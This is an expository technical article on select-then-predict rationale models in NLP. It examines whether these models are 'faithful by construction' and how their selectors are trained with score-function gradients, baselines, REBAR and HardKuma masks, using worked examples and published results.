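# Select-then-predict rationale models and the claim that they are faithful by construction

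## What a select-then-predict model is and what it claims to guarantee

A select-then-predict model is a text classifier made of two neural networks. The first, the selector, reads the whole input and picks some of its words. The second, the predictor, receives only the picked words and outputs a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Researchers call the picked words the rationale and offer them as the explanation of the prediction.

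Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). They had in mind fields such as medicine, where people who act on a prediction need to check its basis. They called the two parts the "generator" and the "encoder"; other papers call them the extractor and the classifier. The argument for the design is that the predictor never receives the words outside the rationale, so it cannot have used them, and the rationale is therefore a faithful account of the prediction. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what "faithful account" means.

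### One review, step by step

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) shows a short review of a beer's appearance and the words that a model of the 2016 design picked from it. The correct label for the review is "negative".

| Text | Mask | Picked words |
|---|---|---|
| really cloudy, lots of sediment, washed out yellow color | 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 | really cloudy lots; yellow |
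| looks pretty gross, actually, like swamp water | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | (none) |
| no head, no lacing | 1 0 1 0 | no; no |

The mask is the list of zeros and ones. The selector picked six of twenty words, not counting punctuation, a selection rate of 30 per cent. The predictor has to predict "negative" from "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and two instances of "no". It receives none of the words in "pretty gross" or "swamp water", which most human readers would probably have marked first.

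In symbols, the text is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_l)$ and the mask is $z = (z_1, \dots, z_l)$, where each $z_t$ is 0 or 1. The selector defines a probability distribution over masks, and the model draws a mask from it:

$$z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(z \odot x).$$

Here $f$ is the predictor, $\hat{y}$ is its output, and $\odot$ is word-by-word multiplication, which blanks out every word whose mask value is zero. The complement, $(1-z) \odot x$, contains the words the selector did not pick. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) write the whole system as $m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) \odot x)$, where $m_s$ is the selector and $m_p$ is the predictor. The text $x$ appears twice in this formula, in full as the input to the selector and masked as the input to the predictor.

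In the simplest selector of Lei and colleagues, the distribution factors into $p(z \mid x) = \prod_t p(z_t \mid x)$, so each pick is independent of the others given the text. Each probability still depends on the whole text, because a recurrent network runs over it in both directions before computing the probabilities. The chance of picking "yellow" therefore depends on "swamp water" too. The training data contain labels but don't mark which words belong in the rationale. Lei and colleagues wanted a rationale to be short, coherent, and enough to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text.

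### Why attention weights were not enough

The obvious alternative in 2016 was attention, a layer that gives every position in the text a weight and averages the network's internal states by those weights. Researchers often printed the weights as a heat map over the words and treated the highly weighted words as the reason for the output. But each internal state already mixes in information from the rest of the text. As Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) put it in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, a weight on such a state therefore measures unknown interactions among all the words. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) makes the same point, that the weight applies to the word in its context.

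In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) describe a model that gave a film review a score of 0.01, which is strongly negative, with most of the attention on the word "waste". When they moved the attention to other words, chiefly "was", and kept the rest of the model fixed, the score was still 0.01. The two heat maps cannot both be the explanation. They also compared attention with gradients, which measure how far a small change in each word shifts the output. On a large set of film reviews, the average rank correlation between the two was about 0.37 for a network that mixes context into its states and about 0.65 for one that treats each word separately, which supports the diagnosis about context.

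Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in "Attention is not not Explanation". According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they found that the substitute weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. Naim and Asher (2024) argued in *On explaining with attention matrices* that the formal case against attention is mistaken, and they isolated a component of the weights that has a causal role in the output on the tasks they tried. So attention may well be informative in some models, but this is not guaranteed and someone has to check in each case.

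Importance scores that a separate method computes after training have a similar weakness. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, tested three such methods on the 2016 beer model, using only reviews in which, they argued, the words the model had not selected contributed nothing. On the aroma ratings, LIME ranked an unselected word as the most important in 14.8 per cent of reviews, L2X in 13 per cent and SHAP in 4.2 per cent. A model that withholds words from its predictor seemed to avoid this problem.

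### Definitions and test beds

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for the distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) with the example of a judge who sees a prediction of whether someone will reoffend, along with an explanation for it. The worst outcome may be an explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, draws the same distinction and still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions.

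Two further terms, which Yu and colleagues define formally, describe how much of the evidence a rationale holds. Let $R$ be the rationale, $R^c$ the complement, $X$ the full text and $Y$ the label. A rationale is sufficient if the label is as predictable from it as from the full text, $p(Y \mid R) = p(Y \mid X)$. It is comprehensive if the complement leaves more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does, by at least a fixed margin $h$. This is written $H(Y \mid R^c) \geq H(Y \mid R) + h$, where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The words picked from the beer review may well be sufficient, but they are hardly comprehensive, because "pretty gross" is still in the complement. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) gives the same two criteria in words. Both criteria concern the relation between words and labels in the data, so a rationale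 could meet them and still misdescribe what the model did with the words.

Much of the early work used reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. The collection holds about 1.58 million reviews, averaging 145 words, with separate star ratings for appearance, smell, palate, taste and the beer overall. The ratings of different aspects correlate at 63.5 per cent on average, so a model could predict the palate score from remarks about taste. Lei and colleagues therefore selected 80,000 to 90,000 reviews with a weaker correlation for each aspect they studied. They tested on 994 reviews in which earlier researchers had labelled each sentence with the aspect it covers.

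These labels make it possible to measure precision, the share of picked words that lie in the human-marked text. The better of the two 2016 selectors reached 96.3 per cent precision for appearance while picking 14 per cent of the words, compared with 80.6 per cent for an attention baseline at a similar length. This shows only that the selector found the right topic, because any word in the right sentence counts as a hit, and a comma counts as much as "gross". Recall is the share of human-marked words that the selector picked. Human annotations cover about 18 per cent of the words, so a selector limited to 10 per cent can reach a recall of little more than half.

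The other main test bed is ERASER (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that combines seven existing datasets in one format with human rationales.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | effect of a treatment in a clinical trial report | 7,958 | 4,761 |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions on Wikipedia passages | 6,363 | 3,583 |
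| Movie Reviews | positive or negative | 1,600 | 774 |
| FEVER | claim supported or refuted | 97,957 | 327 |
| MultiRC | proposed answer true or false | 24,029 | 303 |
| CoS-E | multiple-choice common sense | 8,733 | 28 |
| e-SNLI | whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | 911,938 | 16 |

ERASER's usual measure of agreement with people is token-level F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose an annotator had marked "cloudy", "sediment", "pretty gross", "no head" and "no lacing" in the beer review, eight words in all. Three of the six words the model picked are among them, so precision is 3/6, recall is 3/8 and F1 is about 0.43. A looser variant counts a stretch the model picked as a match if its overlap with a human-marked stretch is more than half of the text the two cover together.

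Human rationales depend on the instructions given to annotators. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) reports that CoS-E annotators highlighted words that justify the correct answer. In e-SNLI, annotators could mark words only in the second sentence of a neutral pair but had to mark words in both sentences of a contradiction, so the position of the marks partly reveals the label. Agreement with such marks measures plausibility but cannot show what a model used, especially when the model answered incorrectly.

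### What "faithful by construction" can mean

The best-known statement of the guarantee comes from a 2020 paper by Jain and colleagues, whose method FRESH trains the two parts separately. They define an explanation as faithful if it "reflects the information actually used by said model", and argue that their rationales qualify "because this was the only text available to the predictor", however complex the predictor is. DeYoung and colleagues likewise treat models that pick words outright as "inherently faithful", with a footnote that assumes the parts are independent, and for that reason did not run ERASER's faithfulness scores on them. On FEVER, a model of the 2016 design trained on labels alone scored 0.718 on the task, but its rationales had a token F1 of zero against the human ones. The model still counts as faithful because faithfulness is separate from plausibility, so calling a model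 faithful guarantees little to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg disagreed with exempting such models from testing. They called inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise" and argued that these models should face the same tests as all others.

The claim could mean at least three things. The weakest is that no unpicked word reached the predictor. A stronger one is that the predictor based its label on what the picked words mean, for example that "cloudy" affected the label because cloudy beer looks bad. The strongest is that the rationale contains the reasons for the whole system's behavior, including the selector's.

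The architecture guarantees the modest version of the claim, provided that the predictor starts from the raw words. If the selector passed on its own internal states instead, the states at selected positions would carry information about the unselected words. With raw words as input and the mask held fixed, rewriting every unselected word cannot change the output. Attention offers no equivalent guarantee.

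Nothing in the formula makes the predictor use words as a reader would. In the beer review, it received "no" twice, without "head" or "lacing", so a person looking at the rationale cannot tell what the beer lacked. The selector can even encode the label in its choice of tokens, for example by marking full stops in good reviews and commas in bad ones, a problem known as label leakage. Yet *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the design as "ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification". This is correct if "responsible" means that the predictor had no other words to go on, but most readers will take it to mean more than that.

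The claim about the whole system fails for a different reason, and it can fail even when the predictor works as intended. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a review whose author is disappointed that a film about the history of Iran is so short. Suppose that "Iran" predicts negative labels in the training data more reliably than "disappointed" does, because people also write "not disappointed". A selector trained to imitate human rationales can then select "disappointed" because the review contains "Iran". The predictor interprets "disappointed" in its ordinary sense and outputs "negative". Every word the predictor used is in the rationale, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" flips the prediction, and a reader couldn't learn that from the rationale.

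Camburu and colleagues looked for signs of such hidden influence in the 2016 beer model. They fed the selector its own picks as if they were a complete review. If it now picked differently, unpicked words might have shaped the first choice. The picks changed in 15.9 per cent of reviews for appearance, 39.2 per cent for palate and 72.0 per cent for aroma. They note that these are only potential cases, because the selector may simply have dropped a stray "the" the second time. The check can also miss cases, because a selector that signals "positive" by picking just the first word of a review will pick that word again when it is the only one left. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than these percentages. Still, the results make it hard to assume that unpicked words are irrelevant. Camburu (2020), in the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, was drawn to the design partly because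 it sorts words into relevant and presumably irrelevant ones.

The gap matters for the use that motivates Jain and colleagues. They write that without faithful explanations, nobody can know whether a model exploits sensitive features such as gender. But a selector can respond to a gendered word by leaving it out and picking different words. The rationale would then appear not to depend on gender, and the guarantee about the predictor would still hold. So a person who wants to dispute a decision cannot conclude from a word's absence from the rationale that the word made no difference.

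In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) accept that the rationale causes the prediction but deny that this makes it an explanation. They compare the model to an image classifier, whose last layer also works from a condensed version of the input. Researchers rarely offer that condensed version as the reason for the output, because a black-box network produced it. A rationale also comes from a black box, although it is made of words. The comparison seems right about the selector, but it goes a little too far, since a person can read a rationale and disagree with it.

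Jain and colleagues concede in their conclusions that their approach "cannot readily say why this specific rationale was selected in the first place", and that they do not clearly understand how the predictor uses the words it gets.

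## Training the selector by sampling masks

The beer reviews have ratings but no marked words, so the selector has no correct mask to imitate. Lei and colleagues instead trained it by trial and error. The selector draws a few masks at random, the predictor estimates the rating from the words each mask picks, and training raises the probability of the masks that did well. This works with almost any predictor, but the training signal is very noisy.

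### Two selectors and one cost

Lei and colleagues point out that their simplest selector picks each word independently, so it cannot choose a phrase as a unit or skip a word because it has already picked the same word earlier. Suppose that either "pretty gross" or "swamp water" would be enough to rate the beer, and that the selector gives each of the four words a probability of 0.5. It will draw exactly one of the two phrases, with no other words, one time in eight. The other draws contain both phrases, nothing at all, or fragments such as "pretty water".

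Their second selector, the recurrent one, goes through the text from left to right and lets each pick depend on the earlier ones:

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{l} p(z_t \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

A small additional recurrent network tracks the words picked so far, so the selector can learn to pick "gross" after "pretty" and then leave out "swamp water".

Both selectors use the same cost. Lei and colleagues rescaled the star ratings to run from 0 to 1 and treated the task as regression, so the label $y$ is a number. For one aspect, the cost of a mask is

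$$c(z) = \big(f(z \odot x) - y\big)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second adds $\lambda_1$ for every picked word. The third adds $\lambda_2$ for every switch between picked and unpicked words, which favors phrases over scattered words. The researcher sets both weights by hand. For the beer rationales, Lei and colleagues tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$.

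These weights produce penalties about as large as the prediction error. The mask that picks "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and two instances of "no" has six picks and seven switches. With $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$, its penalty is 0.0018 for the words and 0.0042 for the switches, or 0.006 in total. Six words in a single phrase in the middle of the review would have a penalty of 0.003. The best network that read the full text had a mean squared error of 0.0087, an error of roughly half a star. A modest change in the weights can therefore change which words are worth picking.

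The training objective has no term for whether the selected words make sense to a reader. Lei and colleagues assumed that a short selection is interpretable, and they concentrated on making it sufficient. A mask that leads to an accurate prediction for a bad reason gets the same credit as one that does so for a good reason.

### From an impossible sum to a sampled gradient

Training should minimize the expected cost, which is the average over all masks weighted by their probabilities:

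$$\mathbb{E}[c(z)] = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, c(z),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the selector's parameters. A text of $l$ words has $2^l$ masks. That is already 1,048,576 for the twenty-word review, and about $4 \times 10^{43}$ for a review of the average length of 145 words. The penalties are not the obstacle. With independent picks, for instance, the expected number of picked words is just the sum of the probabilities. But the predictor is a neural network whose output can depend on any combination of words, so an exact sum would require running it once per mask.

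Drawing one mask and differentiating through it doesn't work either. Each mask value is 0 or 1, and a tiny change in the selector's parameters almost never flips it, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere.

The solution is to write the gradient itself as an average over masks. Once a mask is fixed, its cost no longer depends on $\theta$, so the derivative acts only on the probability. Multiplying and dividing by that probability then gives

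$$\nabla_\theta \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, c(z) = \sum_z c(z)\, p_\theta(z \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(z \mid x)}{p_\theta(z \mid x)} = \mathbb{E}\big[c(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big].$$

The last step uses the identity $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta = \nabla_\theta p_\theta / p_\theta$. Statisticians call $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ the score, so the estimator is called the score-function gradient. In reinforcement learning it is called REINFORCE. To compute it, one draws a few masks, multiplies each mask's score by its loss, and averages the results.

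*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019), a survey of such methods, explains that the estimator is widely applicable because it is unbiased (correct on average) and requires only the value of the cost function, not its derivative.

The predictor is easier to train. Its parameters affect the loss but not the probabilities of the masks, so its gradient is the ordinary gradient of the loss, averaged over the same sampled masks. In each training step, the predictor learns to do better on the words it received, and the selector learns which masks had a low loss. The selector gets a single loss value for the whole mask, with no indication of which word choices were responsible for it.

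### A worked example with two words

For example, an independent selector might pick each word of a two-word text with probability 0.5. The selector computes each probability from a number called a logit, and a logit of 0 gives 0.5. For the first word, the score with respect to its logit is $z_1 - p_1$, which is +0.5 if the selector picked the word and −0.5 if it didn't. The table gives an assumed cost for each of the four masks.

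| Picked words | Cost | Score, first word | Cost × score | (Cost − 0.35) × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.075 |
| first only | 0.1 | +0.5 | +0.05 | −0.125 |
| second only | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.30 | −0.125 |
| both | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.10 | −0.075 |

Picking the first word lowers the cost by 0.4 whether or not the second is picked, so training should raise the first word's logit. All four masks are equally likely, so the exact gradient is the average of the fourth column, −0.1. Training moves against the gradient and therefore raises the logit.

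A single sampled mask gives a much less reliable estimate of the gradient. The values in the fourth column have a standard deviation of about 0.177, nearly twice the size of the gradient, and two of the four have the wrong sign. If the selector draws "first only", the best mask, the update makes the selector less likely to choose the first word. This is because every cost in the example is positive, so each update makes the mask just drawn less likely. The reduction is larger for higher-cost masks, and only the average over many draws moves the selector in the right direction.

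The last column shows the values after subtracting the mean cost, 0.35, from each cost. The average is still −0.1, but all four values now have the right sign and the standard deviation falls to 0.025. Without the subtraction, an estimate this precise would require averaging over 50 masks.

### Baselines and control variates

The subtracted number is called a baseline. The probabilities of all masks always add up to one, so raising some must lower others, and the score therefore averages to zero. A constant times the score also averages to zero, so subtracting the baseline leaves the average unchanged. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) makes the same argument for baselines that are functions of other quantities, provided they don't depend on the sample whose gradient they correct.

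The best constant is not always the mean cost. *Collective is different* (2025), a paper on self-organized patterning that uses the same estimator, derives the constant that minimizes the total variance:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[c(z)\,\lVert S \rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S \rVert^2\big]},$$

where $S$ is the vector of scores. This is an average of the costs that gives more weight to masks with large scores. In the two-word example all scores have the same size, so the formula gives the mean, 0.35. If the selector picks a word with probability 0.9, however, the score is 0.1 when it picks the word and −0.9 when it doesn't, and the rare masks without the word count for much more.

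A constant baseline helps less with the second word. Picking that word raises the cost by only 0.1, so the exact gradient for its logit is 0.025. The standard deviation of a single estimate is about 0.20 without a baseline and still 0.10 with one, four times the gradient. Most of the remaining noise comes from whether the first word is picked, which changes the cost by 0.4 and has nothing to do with the second word. In a beer review, the picks for about 144 other words add noise to each word's estimate in the same way. Mohamed and colleagues point out that every additional term in the cost adds variance, even if it is unrelated to the parameter in question. For a cost that is a sum of $D$ terms, the variance can grow with the square of $D$.

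A better baseline for the second word would depend on whether the selector picked the first word. The average cost is 0.15 when it did and 0.55 when it didn't. Subtracting whichever applies makes every estimate for the second word exactly 0.025. This removes all the noise here because the effects of the two words add up. In a real review, words interact ("not" changes what "bad" contributes), and someone would have to train a network to predict the baseline.

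The loss also differs between texts. A review that is hard to rate produces a high loss under every mask, so subtracting the same constant for all reviews penalizes masks for the review's difficulty. *INVASE* (Yoon and colleagues, 2019), a method for selecting input variables in any kind of data, addresses this by adding a third network, called the baseline network. This network predicts the label from the full input, and training subtracts its loss from the predictor's loss. The selector therefore learns from how much worse the prediction is with the selected variables than with all of them. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) note in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the baseline network reduces the variance without changing the objective. It also does not prevent label leakage, which they found in INVASE.

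Baselines are the simplest kind of control variate. A control variate is a quantity that rises and falls with the noisy estimate and whose own average one can find accurately by other means. Subtracting it cancels the noise they share, and adding back its average keeps the result unbiased. Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017), in *REBAR*, built one from a softened copy of the mask. To pick a word with probability $p$, one can draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, compute

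$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u},$$

and pick the word if $s$ is at least zero. Replacing this threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve gives a mask value between 0 and 1. The softened mask costs about as much as the real one, so the score-function estimates for the two have much of their noise in common. But the softened cost has a second, much quieter gradient estimate, because one can differentiate through a smooth curve. REBAR subtracts the noisy estimate for the softened mask and adds the quiet one.

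A plain version of this idea did not beat existing methods, but it worked well once Tucker and colleagues redrew the softened mask so that it agreed with the picks actually made. On their image-modeling tasks, the resulting estimator, REBAR, had the lowest variance of the unbiased estimators they compared, though each step took twice the computation of the simpler ones. REBAR requires a predictor that accepts fractional mask values, so it is less general than the score-function gradient. Jethani and colleagues used it to train the selector of their method, REAL-X.

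Lei and colleagues used the plain estimator and mentioned variance reduction only as a possible improvement.

### Results on the beer reviews

Even so, their model found the right parts of the reviews. The table gives precision in per cent, with the selection rate in brackets. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) reports almost the same figures for a reimplementation of the model.

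| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 (13) | 21.6 (7) | 24.9 (7) |
| Attention | 80.6 (13) | 88.4 (7) | 65.3 (7) |
| Independent selector | 94.8 (13) | 93.8 (7) | 79.3 (7) |
| Recurrent selector | 96.3 (14) | 95.1 (7) | 80.2 (7) |
| Reimplementation by Bastings and colleagues | 94.8 (13) | 95.1 (7) | 80.5 (7) |

The recurrent selector generally learned faster, but the independent one performed almost as well by the end. Both had low precision in the first few epochs and then improved sharply, as expected of a method that must sample good masks by chance before it can reinforce them.

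Any word in a sentence about the right aspect counts as a hit, so these figures support the claim that the selector can distinguish smell from palate without being trained on annotations. They don't show whether the selected words express the reviewer's opinion, whether they are enough to predict the rating, or how the predictor used them.

The training data also helped, because Lei and colleagues selected reviews in which the aspects were less correlated. They predicted each aspect's rating from the other ratings with a linear regression and kept the reviews with the largest errors. In these reviews, remarks about taste are a poor guide to the smell rating, so selecting the wrong sentence increases the training loss. They left out taste as a target because its correlation with the overall rating remained above 50 per cent. The precision figures probably overstate how well the selector would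 do on ordinary reviews, where the wrong sentence is often nearly as predictive as the right one.

Separate evidence on sufficiency comes from a model trained to predict all aspects together. Its error came close to that of the full-text network when the selector picked only a small part of the review. Lei and colleagues also tried the method on AskUbuntu, a forum for technical questions, where the task was to find earlier questions similar to a new one. With about 12 per cent of the words, the recurrent model reached a mean average precision (a score for ranked search results) of 54.6 on the test set, compared with 53.0 for the full body of the question and 60.0 for its title. So the selector removed some noise from the questions, but the human-written titles were still better summaries.

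The method did less well on short sentences. Bastings and colleagues tested it on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film-review sentences labelled in five classes from very negative to very positive. The score-function model was 42.2 per cent accurate when it selected around 40 per cent of the text. A network that read all the text reached 47.4 per cent, and HardKuma, their differentiable alternative, reached 45.8 per cent with a similar amount of text.

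### Unstable runs and sensitive weights

Lei and colleagues reported one precision figure per aspect and did not report how much it varied across repeated runs. Jain and colleagues later trained a version of the model built on BERT, a pretrained language network, with five random seeds per dataset. On SST with two classes, the F1 score for predicting the label averaged 0.74 but ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, while the full-text model stayed between 0.89 and 0.90. The worst run was no better than guessing, and it differed from the best run only in its seed. Scores varied much less on AGNews, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, where they ranged from 0.90 to 0.92.

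A baseline may not solve this problem as clearly as the two-word example suggests. In *SPECTRA*, Guerreiro and Martins (2021) trained the 2016 model with and without a moving-average baseline, which subtracts the average loss of recent training steps. The table shows mean scores over five seeds, with the lowest and highest in brackets. Scores are F1, except for beer, where they are squared errors and lower is better.

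| Dataset | No baseline | Moving-average baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.76 (0.71–0.80) | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) |
| AGNews | 0.92 (0.92–0.92) | 0.92 (0.92–0.93) |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.84 (0.72–0.88) | 0.82 (0.72–0.88) |
| Hotel reviews | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.56 (0.34–0.64) |
| Beer reviews | 0.018 (0.016–0.020) | 0.019 (0.017–0.020) |

The baseline narrowed the spread on SST, made no difference on IMDB, and did considerably worse on hotels. When the rationale had to be one continuous stretch of text, token F1 against human rationales on beer improved from 0.35 (0.18–0.42) to 0.41 (0.37–0.42). Five seeds are too few to settle small differences, but the results clearly don't match the seven-fold reduction in the toy example. One reason is that a moving average removes only the part of the cost that all reviews and all masks share. Another may be that a less noisy gradient doesn't help if the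 selector and the predictor can settle into several solutions and the seed determines which one.

Both comparisons may also be a little unfair to the 2016 model. Because many runs ended with the selector picking everything or nothing, both teams fixed the rationale length at test time, for example by taking the 20 per cent of words with the highest scores. The predictor then received rationales of a different length from those it had trained on. Guerreiro and Martins found that HardKuma did well only with its own rule for picking words at test time, so this mismatch could explain some of the poor scores.

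The penalty weights are also hard to set, because one can't predict from $\lambda_1$ how many words the selector will pick. Jain and colleagues applied the penalty only above a desired length, but still had to try 20 combinations of the two weights, and many of these runs never came near that length. They had to search again for each new length. The right values also depend on the task. For AskUbuntu, which used a different kind of prediction loss, Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ between 0.008 and 0.015, at least twenty times the values they used for beer. Bastings and colleagues tried adjusting the weights automatically during training to reach a target selection rate, but with the score-function model this was unstable and sometimes led it to pick every word. They successfully replicated the beer result using the weights that Lei and colleagues had published, so the result is reproducible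 with known settings, but this doesn't show that such settings are easy to find.

Recent papers tend to avoid the score-function gradient. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) cites its high variance as a problem, and *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) says the standard model samples its masks with Gumbel-softmax, a softened sampling formula that gradients can pass through.

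## Training the selector through differentiable masks

The score-function gradient uses only the total loss for each sampled mask. Because the predictor is a neural network, backpropagation through it could compute how the loss responds to each word separately, but the mask's jumps between 0 and 1 prevent this. Several later methods therefore use mask values that can vary smoothly. This gives a better training signal, but during training the predictor no longer receives text in which every word is either fully kept or fully removed.

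### Moving the randomness outside

Reparameterization rewrites a random draw as a fixed formula applied to noise that does not depend on the selector. One draws a vector $u$ of random numbers between 0 and 1, one per word, and computes the mask as $z = s_\theta(u, x)$. The parameters $\theta$ now appear only in the formula, so the derivative can move inside the average:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_u\big[c(s_\theta(u,x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\nabla_\theta\, c(s_\theta(u,x))\big].$$

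Ordinary backpropagation computes the right-hand side for each draw, provided that both the formula and the predictor are differentiable.

In the two-word example, if the cost varies linearly with fractional mask values, then $c = 0.5 - 0.4z_1 + 0.1z_2$. The derivative is −0.4 for the first word and 0.1 for the second on every draw, so whether the first word is selected no longer adds noise to the second word's estimate. Words in a real review interact, so some of the noise would return.

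The drawback of differentiable masks is that the predictor's input can contain partly masked words. A mask value of 0.5 for "gross" multiplies the word's embedding, the vector that represents it, by 0.5.

### HardKuma, step by step

Bastings and colleagues wanted mask values that could be exactly 0 or exactly 1 and still have a usable gradient. For each word, their selector outputs two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$. These set the shape of a Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and closely resembles the better-known Beta distribution. Its cumulative distribution function, the probability of a value of at most $k$, is $F(k) = 1 - (1 - k^a)^b$, which is easy to invert. The selector then produces a mask value in three steps from a uniform random number $u$:

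$$k = \big(1 - (1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}, \qquad t = l + (r-l)\,k, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, t)).$$

The first step turns the noise into a Kumaraswamy draw. The second stretches the range from (0, 1) to $(l, r)$, where $l$ is slightly below 0 and $r$ slightly above 1. The third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The table shows four draws with $a = b = 0.5$, $l = -0.1$ and $r = 1.1$.

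| Noise $u$ | Kumaraswamy draw $k$ | Stretched value $t$ | Mask value $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.260 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 |

The mask value is 0 when $k \le 0.1/1.2 \approx 0.083$, which has probability $F(0.083) = 1 - (1 - \sqrt{0.083})^{0.5} \approx 0.157$. It is 1 when $k \ge 1.1/1.2 \approx 0.917$, which has probability $1 - F(0.917) \approx 0.206$. The remaining 64 per cent of draws give a value between 0 and 1. Without the stretching, exact zeros and ones would have probability zero.

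Clipping also makes the derivative zero for some draws, because a small change in $a$ or $b$ can't move a value that is already clipped. In this example, 36 per cent of draws therefore contribute nothing to the gradient of the prediction loss. The gradient estimate is still correct on average, but if the selector sets a word to zero on nearly every draw, the prediction loss provides almost no gradient that could lead it to select the word again.

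At test time the model doesn't sample the mask. It uses whichever outcome is most probable for each word, which can be 0, 1 or a fraction. If it is a fraction, the mask value is the mean of the Kumaraswamy distribution, about 0.53 for $a = b = 0.5$. Bastings and colleagues count every word with a nonzero value as picked, so a reader who sees "gross" in the rationale can't tell whether the predictor received it at full strength or about half. These fractions could also carry information about the label.

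### Setting the length instead of the penalty

The probability of an exact zero has a closed form, and so does the expected number of picked words:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathbb{1}[z_t \neq 0]\Big] = \sum_t \Big(1 - F\Big(\tfrac{-l}{r-l};\, a_t, b_t\Big)\Big).$$

For a twenty-word review with $a = b = 0.5$ everywhere, this gives 16.9 words, a selection rate of 84 per cent. The expected number of switches between picked and unpicked words has a similar formula. (In the beer model each pick also depends on earlier ones, so there the formulas apply along one sampled sequence of picks.)

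Bastings and colleagues use the first formula to aim for a chosen rate. They replace the fixed penalty weight with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight that training itself adjusts:

$$\max_\lambda \min_{\theta, \phi}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda\,\big(R(\theta) - \rho\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss, $\phi$ the predictor's parameters, $R$ the expected selection rate and $\rho$ the target. If the target is 30 per cent and the selector is at 84, the gap is 0.54, and $\lambda$ grows in proportion to it at every step until the penalty starts to shorten the rationales. Once the rate falls below the target, $\lambda$ shrinks again. The researcher chooses a rate, which has an obvious meaning, instead of searching for a weight such as 0.0003. For the beer reviews they still chose the weight on switches by hand.

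On beer this worked as intended, but other teams had more trouble. Guerreiro and Martins found that HardKuma picked an average of 3 per cent of the words in IMDB film reviews, where they had set other methods to 20 per cent. On beer, its average rate ranged from zero to 17 per cent across five seeds. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, report rates from 1.9 per cent on IMDB to 56.8 per cent on the sentences of SST. The constraint applies to the average over the training data, so it doesn't fix the rate for a single text or a new kind of text. Chrysostomou and Aletras's model trained on SST picked only 32.7 per cent of the words in Yelp reviews.

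### Better precision on beer

At the same selection rates, HardKuma was more precise than the score-function model that Bastings and colleagues had reimplemented.

| Aspect | Words picked (%) | Score-function model, precision (%) | HardKuma, precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13 | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| Smell | 7 | 95.1 | 96.8 |
| Palate | 7 | 80.5 | 89.8 |

The gain on palate is substantial. HardKuma also predicted the ratings more accurately from short rationales, though the difference shrank as the models selected more text. On SST, where annotators had rated the sentiment of individual words, it left out relatively more of the neutral ones. These results are good evidence that HardKuma as a whole works better on these data. But it changes the gradient, the length penalty and the mask values at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them helped.

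### Concrete gates and straight-through gradients

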